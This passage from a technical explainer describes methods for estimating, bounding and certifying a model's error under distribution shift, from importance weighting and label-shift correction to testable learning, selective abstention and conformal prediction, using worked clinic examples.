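The problem also affects models that return a list of plausible answers instead of one. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) study lists that must contain the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time for every true class, including rare ones. A model can always meet this requirement by listing every class, so they ask how short the lists can be without labels from the new environment.

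Suppose that all of the clinic's ill patients show the sign in one world and only half do in another, while 10.8% of all patients show it in both. To cover 90% of ill patients in the second world, the lists must include "ill" for at least 80% of patients without the sign. The clinic can't tell the worlds apart, so it must do the same in the first, where "ill" then appears needlessly on about 714 lists per 1,000 patients. Han and colleagues prove that no rule, even a randomized one, can avoid this kind of excess without labels from the new environment. They stress that this applies when the shift is unrestricted, and that label-free guarantees are possible under covariate shift or label shift.

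### Calibration and models that judge other models

In the preprint that derived a limit on measuring calibration from labels, Wang also claims that any estimate of expected calibration error made without labels is off by at least 0.5 in the worst case. The proof, which reuses the indistinguishability argument, compares a calibrated model with one whose true accuracy exceeds its stated confidence by 100 percentage points at every score. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the second model is impossible unless its confidence is always zero. A model that is 90% confident, for example, can be underconfident by at most 10 points.

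The argument still works with different numbers. A calibrated model and a model that is always wrong can give the same scores. The calibration error is zero for the first and equals the average confidence for the second. Without labels, the two look the same, so any estimate of the error is off by at least half the average confidence for one of them. If the average confidence is 90%, the limit is 0.45. If it is 50%, the limit is 0.25, and using a model that is always right for the comparison does not raise it. The corrected limit therefore lies between 0.25 and 0.5, depending on the scores.

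Wang extends the claim to language models that grade other language models. If the judge is given only questions and answers, the limit applies however capable the judge is. This is right as a worst case, but it assumes that the same questions could have different correct answers. The answer to an arithmetic problem follows from the problem, so a judge that can do arithmetic can in effect supply the missing label. A judge cannot work out the diagnosis for a scan in this way if the diagnosis depends on local prevalence. A judge's verdict is therefore only as reliable as its ability to determine the correct outcomes, and someone has to establish that ability separately.

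Wang's experiments add little to this. On the MMLU exam, the correlation between a model's confidence and the size of its calibration error ranged from 0.39 to 0.53 and was not statistically significant for two of three models. Correlations that large fail to be significant only when they rest on few data points, so this is weak evidence that confidence contains no information about calibration.

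### Reweighting the old records

Importance weighting is the standard way to estimate error under covariate shift without new labels. The tester weights each labelled old case by how many times as common its input has become (the ratio r in the earlier formula for lost accuracy) and adds up the weighted errors. Patients with the sign get a weight of 0.108/0.18 = 0.6, and the others get 0.892/0.82 = 1.09. The hospital's original errors, 90 healthy patients with the sign and 10 ill patients without it per 1,000, then count as 54 and 10.9. This gives an estimate of 6.5%, which is correct only for the second of the three environments.

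Even under covariate shift, the weighted estimate is unreliable when the old data contain few cases of a type that is common in the new data. If children were 1 in 1,000 hospital patients but half of the clinic's, each child's record would count 500 times, and in a set of 10,000 records, ten children would determine half of the estimate. Ben-David and colleagues also point out that, with rich inputs such as scans, the same input almost never occurs twice. Any pattern of diagnoses in the two places is then formally compatible with covariate shift, so the assumption is hard to refute even with labels.

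Under label shift, the tester weights by outcome instead. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* uses the model's confusion matrix, which records how often each prediction goes with each true outcome. Write w₁ for the new prevalence of illness divided by the old one, and w₀ for the same ratio for health. At the hospital, 9% of patients are ill with the sign, 9% are healthy with the sign, 1% are ill without it and 81% are healthy without it. The clinic's shares of patients with and without the sign must therefore satisfy

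0.09 w₁ + 0.09 w₀ = 0.108

0.01 w₁ + 0.81 w₀ = 0.892

The solution is w₁ = 0.1 and w₀ = 1.1, which again gives a prevalence of 1%. The weighted error is 0.09 × 1.1 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 10%, as it should be in the first environment. The method works with inaccurate and uncalibrated models, provided the matrix is invertible, which here means that the model must flag ill and healthy patients at different rates.

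*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) extends this to several groups of people whose prevalences change separately. For each group, the error is

prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

where the last factor is the share of healthy people the model flags. Labelled old data provide the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, and unlabelled new data provide the prevalence.

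Estimating a small prevalence requires a large sample. With 1,000 scans, chance alone typically moves the clinic's estimate by 1.2 percentage points, more than the 1% prevalence the clinic is trying to measure. With 10,000 scans, the typical error is 0.4 points.

Unlabelled data can sometimes refute the assumption of label shift. Under label shift, the share of patients with the sign must lie between 10% (if nobody is ill) and 90% (if everybody is), so a share of 5% would show that something other than prevalence had changed. A model with many different scores allows a stricter check, because the distribution of scores at the clinic must be a mixture of the hospital's distributions for ill and healthy patients. But the share of 10.8% in the third environment falls within the allowed range, and the method would report a prevalence of 1% instead of the true 10%.

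*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) uses unlabelled cases to strengthen a test on a few labelled ones, under the same restriction. A change in the inputs is evidence that outcomes have become more or less common only if the distribution of inputs for each outcome has stayed the same. Under that assumption, the test keeps its false-alarm rate even when the model's predictions are poor.

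### Estimates from confidence and agreement

Other estimators depend on unstated assumptions about the shift. The simplest, average confidence, predicts that a model that is 80% confident on average will be right 80% of the time, which is correct if the model is calibrated on the new data. For the clinic, it estimates the error at 6.5%, as importance weighting does, and is right in the same environment.

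Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which needs no calibration. The tester uses labelled old data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate. If the model is wrong on 10% of old cases, the threshold is set so that the least confident 10% fall below it. If 25% of the new cases fall below that threshold, the estimated error rate on the new data is 25%.

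Another approach is to train two copies of a model on the same data with different random settings and use their disagreement rate on new cases as the estimated error. Say 70% of a group of patients are ill, and each copy independently calls 70% of them ill. The copies disagree on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the group, and each is wrong on 42%. At a new clinic where only 20% of such patients are ill, each copy is wrong on 62% of them, but the copies still disagree on 42%.

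Garg and colleagues tested these methods on shifted images and texts, after adjusting the models' confidence on old data. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points. Their version of importance weighting uses only the model's confidence, not the full input.

| Shift | Importance weighting | Average confidence | Agreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
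| Amazon reviews, natural shifts | 2.3 | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Animals, subtypes seen in training | 11.1 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new subtypes | 27.0 | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 31.5 | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC has the smallest error in every row, but its estimates are off by 11 to 18 points when the new data contain kinds of animals or objects absent from training. Users probably need the estimate most in such cases. Labelled data from other shifts helped only partly. Garg and colleagues used shifts with familiar animals to fit a correction for a related method, which is based on the fall in average confidence. On unfamiliar animals, the correction reduced that method's typical error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's was 10.2 without any correction.

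They also describe when ATC is exact and when it fails. In their model of a shift, a classifier relies on one feature that always predicts the label and another that is only correlated with the label. If only that correlation changes, the threshold stays correct and ATC's accuracy estimate is exact. If the values of the first feature become less extreme, ATC overestimates accuracy. A user would need labels to know which change had happened.

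### A bound that depends on one condition

An estimate that is right on average may still be too optimistic about a particular clinic. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, look for an upper limit on the error instead. As in Detectron, they train a second classifier, here called the critic, to agree with the model on old data and disagree on new data. The disagreement discrepancy Δ is the rate of disagreement on the new data minus the rate on the old. The true labels are also a possible critic, and for them

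new error = old error + Δ(model, truth)

holds by definition. The last term is unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the trained critic reaches a discrepancy at least as large. With n old and m new cases, it follows with probability at least 1 − δ that

new error ≤ old error + Δ(model, critic) + √( (n + 4m) log(1/δ) / (2nm) )

where the first two terms on the right are now measurements on the samples. The last term covers chance. It can be large, since one of their test sets had only 68 new cases, which makes it at least 18 points at δ = 1%.

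With a single yes-or-no sign, only four critics are possible. The best one for the clinic labels every patient ill. It disagrees with the model on every patient without the sign, which is 89.2% of patients in the clinic and 82% in the hospital, so Δ is 7.2 points. Ignoring chance variation, the bound is 17.2%, which holds in all three environments in the first table.

On 11 image benchmarks, the true error stayed within the bound for 98.9% of shifts, compared with 30% for ATC, which underestimated the error on the rest. The bound was less precise, differing from the true error by 15.0 points on average, compared with 6.7 for ATC. These figures exclude networks trained by domain-adversarial methods, which try to make old and new inputs look the same inside the network. A critic that uses such a network's features has little information for telling the inputs apart, so it finds a small discrepancy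 whether or not the model is failing. The bound held for only 75% of shifts on these networks, a weakness that Rosenfeld and Garg predicted from the theory. A more cautious version, whose critic uses more of the network's internal features, held every time, but its average gap for ordinary networks was 28.1 points.

Rosenfeld and Garg defend their condition by arguing that if every reasonably simple rule that fits the old labels implies a low error on the new data, a low error is more likely than a very complicated true rule. The condition is an assumption about the environment, and it fails for the clinic if the meaning of the sign changes while its frequency doesn't. Suppose 180 of every 1,000 patients show the sign, as at the hospital, but only 45 of those 180 are ill, and another 55 ill patients lack the sign. The inputs are the same as before, so no critic can find any discrepancy and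 the bound stays at 10%, but the true error is 19%.

A user also can't check the condition before relying on the bound. Rosenfeld and Garg note that the condition is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error, so confirming it requires knowing the model's error on the new data. They could confirm it on some benchmarks because those have labels. They also offer a "validity score", based on how quickly the critic learns to agree with the model on old data. Slow learning suggests that the tester has given the critic too few features to find the largest discrepancy. The score imperfectly tracks how tight the bound is, but a user can't use it to detect that the true labelling lies outside everything the critic could represent. The user does gain a condition that is simple enough to argue about and has a good record on images.

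Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, try to tighten the bound. Where old and new inputs overlap, the critic has to agree with the model on some inputs and disagree on similar ones, which can make the bound too pessimistic. They train another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and give less weight to disagreement on new inputs that resemble old ones. They report tighter bounds that remained reliable on real datasets.

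In return, Mishra and Liu assume that, within the overlap, the model's errors make up no larger a share of the new population than of the old. This assumption can fail even under pure covariate shift. In the referral example, where 60% of patients arrive with the sign, the error rate rises from 10% to 30.5%. Patients with and without the sign are common in both places, so all of them lie in the overlap. Because the new bound leaves out the overlap, it stays at 10%, below the actual error rate, while the original bound gives 52%. Mishra and Liu found that the errors in the overlap changed little in randomly generated data, but confirming this for a real clinic requires diagnoses. Like Rosenfeld and Garg, they also assume that the same rule assigns the labels in both places. Without this second assumption, the bound gains another term, which they say also requires labels from the new environment.

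### Changed patients or faulty data

The patients may not have changed. Suppose the clinic serves the same population as the hospital, but a software fault deletes the sign from 40% of the records that should contain it. Then 108 of every 1,000 patients have a recorded sign, and 54 of them are ill. The other 892 include 46 ill patients, 36 of whom had the sign deleted from their records. Prevalence is still 10%, so the clinic needs to repair the software, and correcting the model's prior for a lower prevalence would make its predictions worse.

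Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, study this kind of confusion with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. They created one shift by including more customers who listen little, and another by setting the recorded activity of a random half of customers to zero, as a failed database join might. They then estimated the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of leavers the model finds with the share of its warnings that are right. One estimate used importance weighting, which assumes that the customers changed. Another used optimal transport, which pairs each new record with an old one and keeps the old label, on the assumption that only the recording changed. The table shows the average error of each estimate, with the old score as a baseline.

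| What changed | Old score | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only where its assumption was true. When both things had changed, a user would have done better to assume the model's performance hadn't changed.

Leest and colleagues propose monitoring the data pipeline. If logs show which records a fault affected, the tester can reproduce the fault on old labelled records, reweight them for changes in the population, and measure the combined effect. In tests with simulated faults on real datasets, separating faults from population changes generally improved the estimates. The method covers only the instrumented parts of the pipeline. At the clinic, the logs could reveal the deleted signs without any diagnoses. But even if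 they showed that every scan had been recorded correctly, the clinic would still not know whether the risk after a positive sign was 8.3%, 50% or 83.3%.

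## Learning algorithms that certify or refuse

The clinic's scans are consistent with several different risks because the chance of illness given the sign may have changed. If one fixed rule determines the outcome in both places, that chance can't change, and unlabelled data become much more useful. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) assumes such a rule. Its algorithms take labelled training cases and unlabelled cases from the new environment, then either return a classifier with a guaranteed error rate there or refuse to return one.

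### What the certificate guarantees

The definition starts with a class of possible rules, such as all straight-line boundaries, and a distribution D of training inputs. An unknown rule f from the class labels every input, old and new. The user chooses a tolerated error rate ε and a failure probability δ. Whatever the distribution of the new inputs, the algorithm must meet two conditions:

1. Soundness: with probability at least 1 − δ, any classifier it returns disagrees with f on at most a share ε of new inputs.
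2. Completeness: if the new inputs also have distribution D, it returns a classifier with probability at least 1 − δ.

Completeness rules out an algorithm that always refuses. But it applies only when the two input distributions are identical, so an algorithm may refuse after any change, even a harmless one. *Tolerant* algorithms must also accept when the distributions are close. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives such algorithms for several of the same classes of rules.

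Soundness limits how often the algorithm issues a bad certificate, but it doesn't limit the share of issued certificates that are bad. Suppose δ is 5% and a company runs the algorithm at 100 clinics, all of which the algorithm should refuse. It could still certify about five of them, and all five certificates would be wrong.

Klivans and colleagues check the old and new inputs only for differences that could make their classifier wrong. Testing whether the inputs have the same distribution would take a number of samples that grows exponentially with d, the number of measurements per patient.

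### Checking a wedge of patients

Suppose a hospital takes two blood measurements from each patient, scaled so that both follow independent normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A straight line through the origin separates patients who do better on drug A from those who do better on drug B. Mathematicians call this kind of rule a halfspace. If v is the unit vector perpendicular to the line and x holds the measurements, the rule is f(x) = sign(v · x). The algorithm then works as follows:

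1. Fit a direction v̂ to the labelled hospital patients. With enough of them, v̂ is very likely to be within a small distance β of v.
2. For each new patient, check whether all directions within β of v̂ give the same answer. Patients for whom they don't are in the "disagreement region".
3. Refuse if more than 3ε/4 of the new patients are in this region. Otherwise, return v̂.

The true direction v is among those checked in step 2, so v̂ gives the same answer as v everywhere outside the disagreement region. Therefore v̂ can be wrong only inside the region, which contains at most 3ε/4 of the sample. The remaining ε/4 allows for the difference between the sample and the clinic's whole population.

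Suppose the fitted line is within 2° of the true one. The disagreement region is then two opposite wedges, each 4° wide, which together cover 8/360 = 2.2% of all directions. The hospital's patients are spread evenly over all directions, so 2.2% of them are in the region. With ε = 5%, the algorithm refuses if more than 3.75% of a new clinic's patients are in the region.

At one clinic, both measurements vary twice as much as at the hospital. A two-sample test would detect the change, but doubling both measurements doesn't change a patient's direction from the origin, so the share in the wedges is still 2.2% and the algorithm issues its certificate. At another clinic, patients cluster near the line, and 300 of 1,000 are in the wedges. The algorithm refuses, because the fitted rule could be wrong about anywhere from none to all of those 300, depending on exactly where the true line runs.

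The published algorithm is stricter than this illustration. It uses β = ε^(3/2)/(10√d), which is about 0.05° here. It divides by √d because inputs with more measurements tend to lie further from the origin, where a small error in the angle matters more.

### When almost all training labels are the same

If the line doesn't have to pass through the origin, the training data may contain almost no information about its direction. Suppose drug B is better only for patients more than five standard deviations from the mean in one particular direction. At the hospital, only one patient in 3.5 million is that far out, so every label in the records is "A". A classifier that always answers "A" is almost perfect there, but it would be wrong about every patient at a clinic that treats only people who need drug B.

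In such cases, the algorithm checks the moments of the new inputs before returning the constant answer. Moments are averages of products of measurements, such as x₁², x₁x₂ and x₁⁴. The algorithm refuses if any moment up to a certain degree differs noticeably from its value at the hospital.

This check limits how many patients can be far out in any direction, including the unknown one. If the moments of degree 2 match, the average squared distance from the origin along any direction is 1, so at most 1/25 = 4% of patients can be more than five standard deviations out. If the moments of degree 4 also match, the average fourth power is 3, and the limit falls to 3/625, or about 0.5%. The required degree grows only like log(1/ε), but the number of moments grows quickly with the degree. With 100 measurements, there are 4.6 million moments up to degree 4 and about 350 billion up to degree 8.

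### Running times and lower bounds

Matching moments also works for more complicated rules, provided that the rule lies everywhere between two low-degree polynomials whose average squared gap is small on the training inputs. The squared gap is a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments of the new inputs match those of the training inputs, the gap is also small on the new inputs, and a polynomial fitted to the training labels remains accurate there.

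Klivans and colleagues give these running times, where Õ hides logarithmic factors:

| Class of rules | Training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Log-concave (includes Gaussian) | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| All halfspaces, labels without errors | Gaussian | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| All halfspaces, labels with errors | Gaussian or random bits | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of ℓ halfspaces | Gaussian or random bits | d^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε²) |
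| Decision trees of size s | Random bits | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

No efficient algorithm exists for some classes, such as monotone rules, under which an extra symptom never changes a diagnosis from ill to healthy. For ε and δ of at most 10% and large d, any algorithm needs at least 2^(0.04d) training cases or at least that many new cases. With 1,000 symptoms, that is about a trillion. When the environment doesn't change, ordinary learning takes 2^Õ(√d) steps for these rules, which is far fewer when d is large.

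If we assume only monotonicity, an old patient's diagnosis almost never determines a new patient's. With 100 independent symptoms, each present in half of all patients, the chance that one patient has every symptom of another is (3/4)^100, or about 3 in 10 trillion.

The slow running time for general halfspaces also seems hard to avoid. In *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) studied algorithms that use data only through approximate averages, as most common methods do. They proved that no such algorithm can certify a single halfspace in polynomial time unless each label makes up at least a fraction ε of the training data.

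### One rule for both places

These certificates don't contradict the result that unlabelled data can't determine a model's accuracy, because the class of rules provides the missing information. If one rule labels every patient correctly in both places, the measurements determine the outcome and the base rate doesn't matter. A clinic where 90% of patients do better on drug A can use the hospital's line without correction. This doesn't apply to the diagnostic model, because no rule based on the sign is always right.

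For such cases, the theory uses a quantity called λ, the smallest combined error that any one rule in the class can achieve:

λ = min over f of ( old error of f + new error of f )

The guaranteed error then rises from ε to ε plus a multiple of λ. For the general method based on moments, the proven bound is 32λ + ε, which is above 100% once λ exceeds 3.1%.

Some dependence on λ is unavoidable. Suppose the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, but every label is reversed. Any classifier that is right about an input in one environment is wrong about it in the other, so λ is 1. Completeness still requires the algorithm to return a classifier, and without new labels it can't detect the reversal, so the classifier is wrong about almost every new input. Klivans and colleagues call this example contrived and think it realistic to assume that λ is small. That may be true for many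 tasks, but *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) points out that λ can't generally be estimated without labels from the new environment.

Stavropoulos improves the rest of the bound. The usual guarantee is λ plus the lowest old error of any rule in the class, plus ε. If nothing has changed and the best rule is wrong 10% of the time, λ is 20% and the guarantee allows an error of 30%. He replaces the last two terms with the shift multiaccuracy error of the classifier h:

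SMAE(h) = max over f of ( share of new inputs where h and f disagree − old error of f )

The proof compares h with f, the rule that achieves λ. The new error of h is at most the new error of f plus the disagreement between h and f on new inputs. That disagreement is at most SMAE(h) plus the old error of f. The two errors of f add up to λ, so the new error of h is at most SMAE(h) + λ.

The clinic where 10.8% of patients show the sign can compute the first term. With a single yes-or-no sign, there are four possible rules. A classifier that answers "ill" at random with the hospital model's probabilities, 50% with the sign and 1.2% without, has an SMAE of 3.5 points whichever of the three earlier environments the clinic is in. But the clinic can't tell which λ to add, because λ is 11% if prevalence fell, 16.5% if outcomes given the sign stayed the same, and 12.8% if false positives became rarer.

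The stronger guarantee also requires more computation. Stavropoulos proves that, for halfspaces with Gaussian training inputs, algorithms based on approximate averages take at least d^Ω(1/ε) time, so the exponent grows at least in proportion to 1/ε.

### Neural networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to rules that output a number, including those a neural network can compute. The algorithm fits a polynomial to the training data using kernel methods, which avoid writing out all the polynomial's terms. It then compares how the relevant combinations of inputs vary in the training data and the new data, and refuses if the two differ too much.

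For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid (smooth, S-shaped) units, the running time is polynomial if the training inputs lie within a bounded region and a technical condition limits extreme values. Slower versions cover deeper networks and unbounded training inputs with sufficiently thin tails. The new inputs can have any distribution, but the new outcomes must not be too extreme. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary, and a user can't check it without labels.

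Networks in practical use are far outside the efficient range. For networks of depth t with k units in the first hidden layer and activations that can't change too steeply, the running time contains the factor

2^Õ( k√k · 2^(t−1) / ε )

With 100 units, a depth of 3 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Current language models have thousands of units per layer and dozens of layers.

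The certificate covers only the polynomial that the algorithm fits, not a network trained by someone else. A clinic with a certified classifier could still use it to check a purchased model, because that model's error is at most the certified error plus the share of patients on whom the two disagree. This would work only if the task were simple enough for a certified classifier to exist.

### Abstaining on single patients

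At the clinic where 300 of 1,000 patients are in the wedges, refusing altogether also withholds correct answers from the other 700. In *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) study learners that abstain case by case. In the basic version, the learner considers every rule in the class that fits the training data perfectly and answers only where all of them agree. If the true rule is in the class, every answer it gives is correct, whatever environment the patient comes from. The learner doesn't need unlabelled data from the clinic.

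If the true rule is outside the class, the guarantee no longer holds. A larger class makes this less likely, but more rules would then fit the records and give different answers for new patients, so the learner would abstain more often. With a class as flexible as large neural networks, the networks that fit the records will usually give different answers for a new patient, so the learner would usually abstain.

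Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, allow a few errors in return for more answers. Their algorithm, Rejectron, uses unlabelled new cases, like Detectron:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled cases.
2. Look for another classifier in the class that agrees with h on almost all training cases but disagrees with it on many new ones.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree, and repeat step 2 on the remaining cases.
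4. Stop when there is no such classifier left.

The true rule is in the class and agrees with h on almost all training cases. So when the search stops, the true rule can disagree with h on only a few of the remaining new cases. Each round removes few training cases, so the learner seldom abstains on patients like those at the hospital.

The guarantee is that the share of old cases refused and the share of new cases answered wrongly add up to at most ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ε is √(d/n), where d is the class's VC dimension (a measure of its flexibility) and n is the number of cases. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, ε is 1%. Ordinary learning would achieve about 0.01% if the environment did not change, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the square root is unavoidable when it can.

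The error rate is the share of all new cases, including refused ones, that the learner answers wrongly. If ε is 1% and the learner answers for only 2% of patients, half of its answers could be wrong. There is also no fixed limit on refusals in the new environment. A learner trained on adults may refuse every patient at a children's hospital.

Imperfect rules make the guarantee much weaker. If the best rule is wrong on 1% of cases in both places, errors and refusals together can't be guaranteed to stay below the order of √0.01 = 10%. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, make the trade-off explicit. If the learner may refuse a share r of old cases, their bound on new errors is

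λ_new + (λ_old + lowest old error) / r + ε

where λ_old and λ_new are the two parts of λ. With r = 5% and an old error of 1% in both places in the bracket, the middle term alone is 40%. Their main advance is in speed. For rules that combine s alternative lists of conditions, such as "ill if A and B, or if C and not D", the exponent of d falls from about √s to the order of (log s)².

The work on testable learning is theoretical, but Goldwasser and colleagues also ran a small experiment on handwriting. They trained a classifier on lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. In another test, they imitated a spammer by finding letters the classifier got wrong and repeating them many times. A variant of Rejectron that ignores the training labels achieved high accuracy in these tests and refused mostly capitals or repeated errors. Goldwasser and colleagues warn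 against using such learners where uneven refusals would themselves be harmful, such as when a system trained mostly on light-skinned faces refuses mostly dark-skinned ones.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that refusing whole batches is computationally equivalent to choosing which cases to refuse, if the training inputs can have any distribution, although refusing whole batches looks easier. Whenever a batch learner refuses, it has detected a difference between the training inputs and the new ones. Running it repeatedly on parts of the data can divide the inputs into regions where it accepts, regions with hardly any training cases, and regions with hardly any new cases. The combined learner abstains only in regions with hardly any training cases.

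Case-by-case learning of halfspaces is believed to be intractable when the training inputs are arbitrary, so learning that refuses whole batches is now believed to be intractable too. Efficient certificates for halfspaces therefore need assumptions about the training data, such as Gaussian inputs. The hospital can at least test those assumptions on its own records.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues also avoided the difficulty for halfspaces by letting the learner query the labels of inputs it chooses before it receives any new cases. This would suit a task where an expert or a simulator can label any input on request, but not medical diagnosis, because a hospital can only diagnose real patients.

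## Guarantees from labelled deployment samples, and monitoring over time

Once the clinic has labels of its own, it no longer has to assume a fixed rule or a particular kind of shift. Suppose it picks 300 of its patients at random, confirms their diagnoses, and finds that the hospital's model missed no illness. If the true rate of missed illness were p, the chance of 300 patients without a miss would be (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% for p = 1%. The clinic can therefore be 95% confident that the model misses illness in at most 1% of its patients. For n patients without a miss, solving

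(1 − p)^n = 0.05

gives p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. This holds for any model, however complex. It assumes only that the patients are independent draws from the population the model will go on to serve.

If there are failures, the limit is the failure rate p at which that many or fewer would occur with a probability of 5%. Three misses in 300 patients give a limit of 2.6%. When few patients are ill, a limit computed over all patients is only a weak limit on misses among the ill. For a stronger one, the clinic has to count ill patients alone, and 30 of them without a miss give a limit of about 10%. If 1% of patients are ill, finding 30 takes about 3,000 diagnoses.

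### Good models without certificates

A model can meet a target and still fail to get a certificate. If it misses illness in 0.5% of patients, the chance of no misses in 300 patients is only 22%. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate how often this happens to gates, which let a model act when its confidence is high enough and pass all other cases to a person. Suppose 5% of the answers a gate lets through are wrong, and the tester wants 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 10%. The tester needs 179 labelled answers for an 80% chance of getting this certificate. To certify 50 types of request separately, the tester must divide the allowed 5% chance of a wrong certificate among them, and needs 450 answers of each type. If the true error rate is 9%, the tester needs 13,407 of each type.

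A strict accuracy target can therefore make a gate block most of a model's outputs. For a language model that chooses software tools, Priye and colleagues could certify a gate that let through 79% of calls when at least 80% of the calls let through had to be right. The share let through fell to 17% when the target was raised to 90%.

The 3/n rule also requires the tester to fix the number of cases in advance. Someone who keeps testing until 300 patients in a row are free of misses will eventually succeed, though with a miss rate of 2% this takes about 21,000 patients on average. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) derives a certificate that remains valid whenever the tester stops and whichever candidate the tester picks. With three candidates and no errors, its upper limit on the error rate is 7.0% after 256 cases and 2.1% after 1,024,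 where 3/n would give 1.2% and 0.3%.

To measure what happens without this protection, Li and Long also chose the best-looking way of running a language model on school mathematics problems and computed ordinary error bars for it. The error bars were too optimistic in up to 22.5% of random splits of the data, although the nominal rate was 5%. Their certificate was never too optimistic, but it was loose. On the full test set it certified an error rate of 10.9%, when the rate on held-out problems was 3.9%.

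### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, guarantees something different. It replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, describe the common "split" version:

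1. Take a trained model and n labelled cases from the new environment that played no part in its training.
2. Give each case a score for how badly the model's prediction fits the outcome, such as the size of the error.
3. Choose the share α of misses to tolerate. Sort the scores, and let q be the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new case, output every answer whose score would be at most q.

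Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital, and its errors for nine past patients were 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 4, 5 and 9 days. With α = 20%, the position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so q is the eighth-smallest error, 5 days. If the model predicts 12 days for a new patient, the output is 7 to 17 days.

The proof assumes only exchangeability and uses the same ranking argument as the false-alarm bound of CALD, the shift detector for prior-fitted networks. If the new patient comes from the same population as the nine others, the new error is equally likely to take any rank from first to tenth. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case it is at most 5 days. Ties can only raise this probability. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so a poor model's intervals are wide but still valid.

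The 80% is an average over possible sets of past patients as well as over new patients. For a particular set of nine past patients, the share of future stays inside the intervals typically differs from 80% by about 12 percentage points. With 1,000 past patients, the difference is typically 1.3 points.

### Patients the average leaves out

The guarantee can hold even when the sets fail for all the patients who matter most. Suppose the screening clinic applies the method to the hospital's diagnostic model, using 1,000 labelled patients of its own. Each patient's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. The score is 0.012 for the 891 healthy patients without the sign, 0.5 for the 108 patients with the sign, and 0.988 for the one ill patient without it.

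If the clinic tolerates a miss rate of 11%, q is the 891st smallest score, 0.012. Patients without the sign get the set "healthy", and patients with the sign get an empty set because neither diagnosis has a low enough score. The sets contain the true diagnosis for 89.1% of patients, which meets the guarantee, but for none of those who are ill. If the clinic tolerates 10%, q is 0.5, and patients with the sign get both diagnoses. The sets then contain the true diagnosis for 99.9% of all patients and for nine of the ten who are ill.

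A clinic would prefer 90% coverage for every kind of patient. Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee this coverage for every exact input unless its prediction sets are too large to be useful. As with calibration, this is difficult because almost no exact input occurs twice.

Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement: 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Aiming for 99% coverage overall achieves this, because misses that amount to 1% of all patients can't exceed 10% of such a group. They proved that, in general, no method does much better than this. A clinic can get coverage for a few groups it names in advance by running the procedure separately in each, but every group then needs its own labelled cases.

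Zhou and colleagues choose the groups by how reliable the old model is. Their method, audited conformal prediction, uses some of the new labelled cases to train an audit model that estimates the probability that the old model's answer is right. It uses the remaining labelled cases to set the thresholds. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this amounts to correcting the old model. If the old model answers "ill" and the audit model estimates that such answers are right 8.3% of the time, the corrected probability of "healthy" is 91.7%.

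In one test, the old model was used to detect tumours in tissue images from one hospital, and 10% of the new images came from another. Ordinary conformal prediction reached 90% coverage overall, but less on images where the old model was unreliable. The audited versions covered more of those images with prediction sets of similar size. A fully retrained model also improved coverage on those images, but its sets were larger and varied little in size between easy and hard images.

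One version of the method guarantees coverage separately for cases that the audit model rates as reliable and as unreliable. For the cases that really are unreliable, the guarantee falls to

1 − α − (1 + α) × (share of all cases in the wrong group) / (share of cases that are unreliable)

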